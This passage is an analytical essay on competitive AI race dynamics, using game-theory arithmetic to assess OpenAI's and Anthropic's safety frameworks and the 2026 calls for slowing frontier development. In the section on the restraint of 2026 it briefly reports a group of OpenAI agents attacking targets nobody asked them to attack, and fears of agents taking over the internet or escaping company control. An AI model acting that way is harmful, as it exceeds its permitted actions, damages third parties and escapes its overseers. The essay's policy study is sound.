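Several authors deny that racing is in a developer's interest. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A race defeats itself only if the danger grows faster than the prize or racing provokes the rival. The technology's potential for enormous harm isn't enough, because the same power makes it worth winning. If the prize for rushing alone and the loss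 from disaster are both ten times larger in the game of holding and rushing, rushing alone is worth 200 and beats holding by more than before.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that supporters underestimate the dangers, may overestimate the benefits and overlook how racing encourages opponents to race. This encouragement can change which choice is better in the original game. Suppose a rival who sees the developer rush is certain to follow, so that rushing is worth −16. Holding is then better if there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the rival would hold in return. This applies only if the rival can observe the choice and respond in time. If both choose in secret, rushing is still better.

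Verification can provide that opportunity. Suppose both developers agree to hold, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* early enough for the other developer to rush too. Cheating is then worth 20 − 36*d*, which is less than the 15 from keeping the agreement if *d* is above 14 per cent, so even poor inspections would be enough. But if limited liability caps each developer's loss at 10, cheating is worth 38 − 27*d*, and inspectors would have to catch more than 85 per cent of cheats. An agreement between firms that escape most of the damage needs much better inspections, or penalties for cheating that don't depend on a disaster.

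Rivals can also make restraint more rewarding. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side would lose more by ending the exchange than it would gain by cheating. But when the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

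A windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to share very large profits, directly reduces the reward for winning. In the original game, if a sole rusher had to give the other developer more than 6.25 of its 50 units, each developer would do better to hold, whatever the other did. That share is only an eighth of the prize, but the winner may by then be powerful enough to break its promise.

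## What AI developers have said and done about risk under competition

The companies building the most capable AI systems describe their position much as the race models do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have safety policies that take rivals' actions into account. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both men run companies that sell the technology, so their statements are better evidence of the reasons they are willing to give in public than of the reasons they act on.

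### Three reasons for going ahead

Amodei gives three reasons for building a technology he considers dangerous: its benefits are worth the risk, others will build it anyway, and a careful developer should be at the front.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. An expected-utility maximiser would make this comparison, whereas someone following maximax would consider only the best possible outcome.

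In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices. Unlike an optimism weight, this optimism is about the probability of harm, so evidence can count against it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it.

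According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (12 September 2026), a head of safety at Anthropic estimated the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent. Growiec and Prettner (2025) had attributed estimates of 10 to 25 per cent to heads of AI companies. By the break-even formula, a 10 per cent risk of ruin is worth taking over a safe alternative if the prize is worth more than a ninth of the loss, and a 25 per cent risk if it is worth more than a third. Someone who quotes such a figure and continues developing AI may therefore just value the prize very highly. The estimates also omit how likely the catastrophe would be if the speaker's own company stopped, which is needed to tell whether continuing adds to the danger.

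Some AI developers argue that if they hold back, others will build AI anyway. Amodei warns that holding back may put the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic makes the same argument about careless companies, saying that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Someone who thought every option could end in the same disaster might defend this with the argument from a shared worst case, under which any positive optimism weight favours the biggest prize. Anthropic's argument is closer to expected utility or to Bostrom's maxipok rule, because Anthropic claims that a lone pause could make the world less safe. The existence of rivals is not enough to support that claim. In the game of holding and rushing, a second developer that joined in only raised the risk. Anthropic's argument works only if a careful developer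 lowers the total risk by joining the race, for example by doing safety research that the others adopt. Anthropic also conceded in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Those who argue for being at the front try to explain how joining could lower the risk. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy one that behaves responsibly and succeeds commercially. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies almost always become much more interested in it. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he describes AI development as an experiment and says Anthropic is trying to put guardrails on it. This reasoning resembles maxipok because it compares the overall chance of disaster with and without the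 company.

Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose that launching a powerful AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster, that copying Anthropic's practices would cut this to 15 per cent, and that each year of safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk, as in one of Bostrom's examples. If Anthropic's being at the front brought the launch forward by 2.7 years, the lost research would push the risk back up to 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and anyone arguing for leading needs real ones. The argument also supports being careful more than being first, since Amodei thinks that other companies would still copy Anthropic to some extent if it were behind. thezvi makes the same point and doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough to justify the extra speed.

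### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level might help a novice create a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level might help an expert create a dangerous new one, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. It must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

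If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards that it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and it can then make the change only if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

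Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another that is just as capable. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped only 40 per cent, attackers would mostly choose the rival, and OpenAI could relax its own safeguards somewhat without doing much harm. But stopping 41 per cent would be enough to meet the requirement to stay ahead of the rival, so the protection depends mostly on the judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

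That judgement is hard to apply when several companies make it separately. If each of ten developers adds half a percentage point to the risk of disaster and considers this too little to matter, together they add five percentage points. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do and one company cannot keep it low alone. Its remaining commitments depend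 on its position relative to its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good |
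| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the kind of race in which developers have the strongest incentive to cut corners. The policy also requires delay only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty about them removes the obligation to wait. If Anthropic were 90 per cent sure of each of five competitors' safeguards, and these judgements were independent, it would be only 59 per cent sure that all five were safe.

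The commitment that applies to a clear leader resembles the strongest team's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice* when all capabilities are public. A large lead allows a long delay, and the obligation ends when the developer loses its lead. Such a rule can produce caution, but the size of the lead limits how much.

Readers objected to the new version. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks that the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. (He was not at Anthropic when it made them.)

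Anthropic has since softened the policy's apparent permission to race. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the commitments do not cover. Neither addition obliges it to pause. A procedural check in the February version may matter more. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway.

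### The restraint of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei said two developments had persuaded him to call for a slower pace. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under OpenAI's framework, harm is severe once it reaches that scale.

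He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He thought current models were far more informative, and that an extra year or two of research before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's timing models support much the same policy. Both arguments favour delay because researchers can learn more in the meantime, so neither needs a pessimistic decision rule.

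Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. This is a fairly good example of the copying that Amodei calls a race to the top, although thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but it would do much less to stop systems from escaping control inside a company or helping to build their own successors.

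Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." If second place were worth nothing, a country that was behind would have the same reason to gamble as the debtor in the casino. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House did back a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A voluntary accord can make such steps more common, but it gives a developer little assurance that a determined rival will comply.

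Anthropic went further on 30 November. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model (the first and most expensive stage of building it) from November to January and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, while smaller research projects continued.

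Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The race models predict this difference for a developer that would accept a strict rule if it also bound its rivals, but a company that wanted credit for a proposal it did not expect to become law might act the same way.

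How much Anthropic gave up is hard to judge. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If so, Anthropic held back while at least one large competitor kept releasing models.

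The effect on safety depends on how fast safety research advances. Suppose the next model carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Six weeks of research would lower that to about 9.9 per cent if a year of research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk, or to 7.7 per cent if a year removes 90 per cent. Even the larger reduction is far smaller than the one Amodei hopes to achieve with an extra year or two, and six weeks is only 6 to 12 per cent of that time.

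Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because nobody outside the company saw the original date. The blog accepts that there was some delay, since Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to competitors. The blog also cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That would be a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, and it is the kind of caution the February policy calls for from a company with a clear lead.

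A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI should become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would restrict the best case as well as the worst, so a maximaxer could accept it only if she thought the best outcome lay below the limit.

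### Telling the explanations apart

None of these statements recommends choosing by the best case alone, and a developer could decide to go ahead under several other rules. Suppose again that a launch gains 100 if the technology is safe and loses 400 if it is not. Four developers might each launch for a different reason and would respond differently if their circumstances changed.

| Why the developer goes ahead | New evidence puts the risk at 40% | Rivals verifiably stop | It must bear the whole loss |
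|---|---|---|---|
| It believes the risk is 10% | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| It follows maximax | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| It believes the risk is 30%, but that a rival would otherwise launch with a risk of 50% | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| It believes the risk is 30%, but bears only a tenth of the loss | Continues | Continues | Stops |

For example, the developer that bears a tenth of the loss values the launch at 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58. If it bore the whole loss, the value would fall to −50. The developer that fears its rival also values its own launch at −50, but prefers this to the −200 it expects if the rival goes first. Only the maximaxer continues in every column. Real companies probably have several of these motives at once, which makes the motives harder to separate.

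Amodei's change of mind is the best evidence against pure maximax. He says that faster progress and the Hugging Face incident persuaded him to slow down. Someone who looked only at the best case would have no reason to respond to a greater chance of disaster. But calling for a slowdown could also serve Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Caution may also reassure customers and regulators, and it did not deter investors. Reuters reports that the shares were up about 10 per cent on the day of the second essay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy them at that day's close.

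Fear of rivals fits the February policy, in which Anthropic made its commitments depend on what competitors do. It fits the November delay less well, since Anthropic waited without any sign that all its competitors had stopped, though a company that believed it had a comfortable lead might also have waited. The other circumstance in the table, full responsibility for the loss, has not arisen. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability rules, under which companies pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, so a careful company could still cause a loss without having to pay for it.

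Records made before each decision would be better evidence. A developer could write down its estimates of the risk of going ahead and the risk of waiting, and the level of risk at which it would stop. Outsiders could then see whether it changed course when its estimates changed. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would notice. The promise would be much easier to check if Anthropic named in advance a test result that would count against safe development. Developers could also give their planned training dates to the independent evaluators, who could confirm any later delay.

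Some of this evidence may come soon, because Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pre-training. If it waits longer while a competitor releases a stronger model and its own shares fall, the delay will be hard to explain by fear of rivals or a wish for good publicity. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless the evaluators can say what standard the safeguards had to meet and whether Anthropic set it beforehand.
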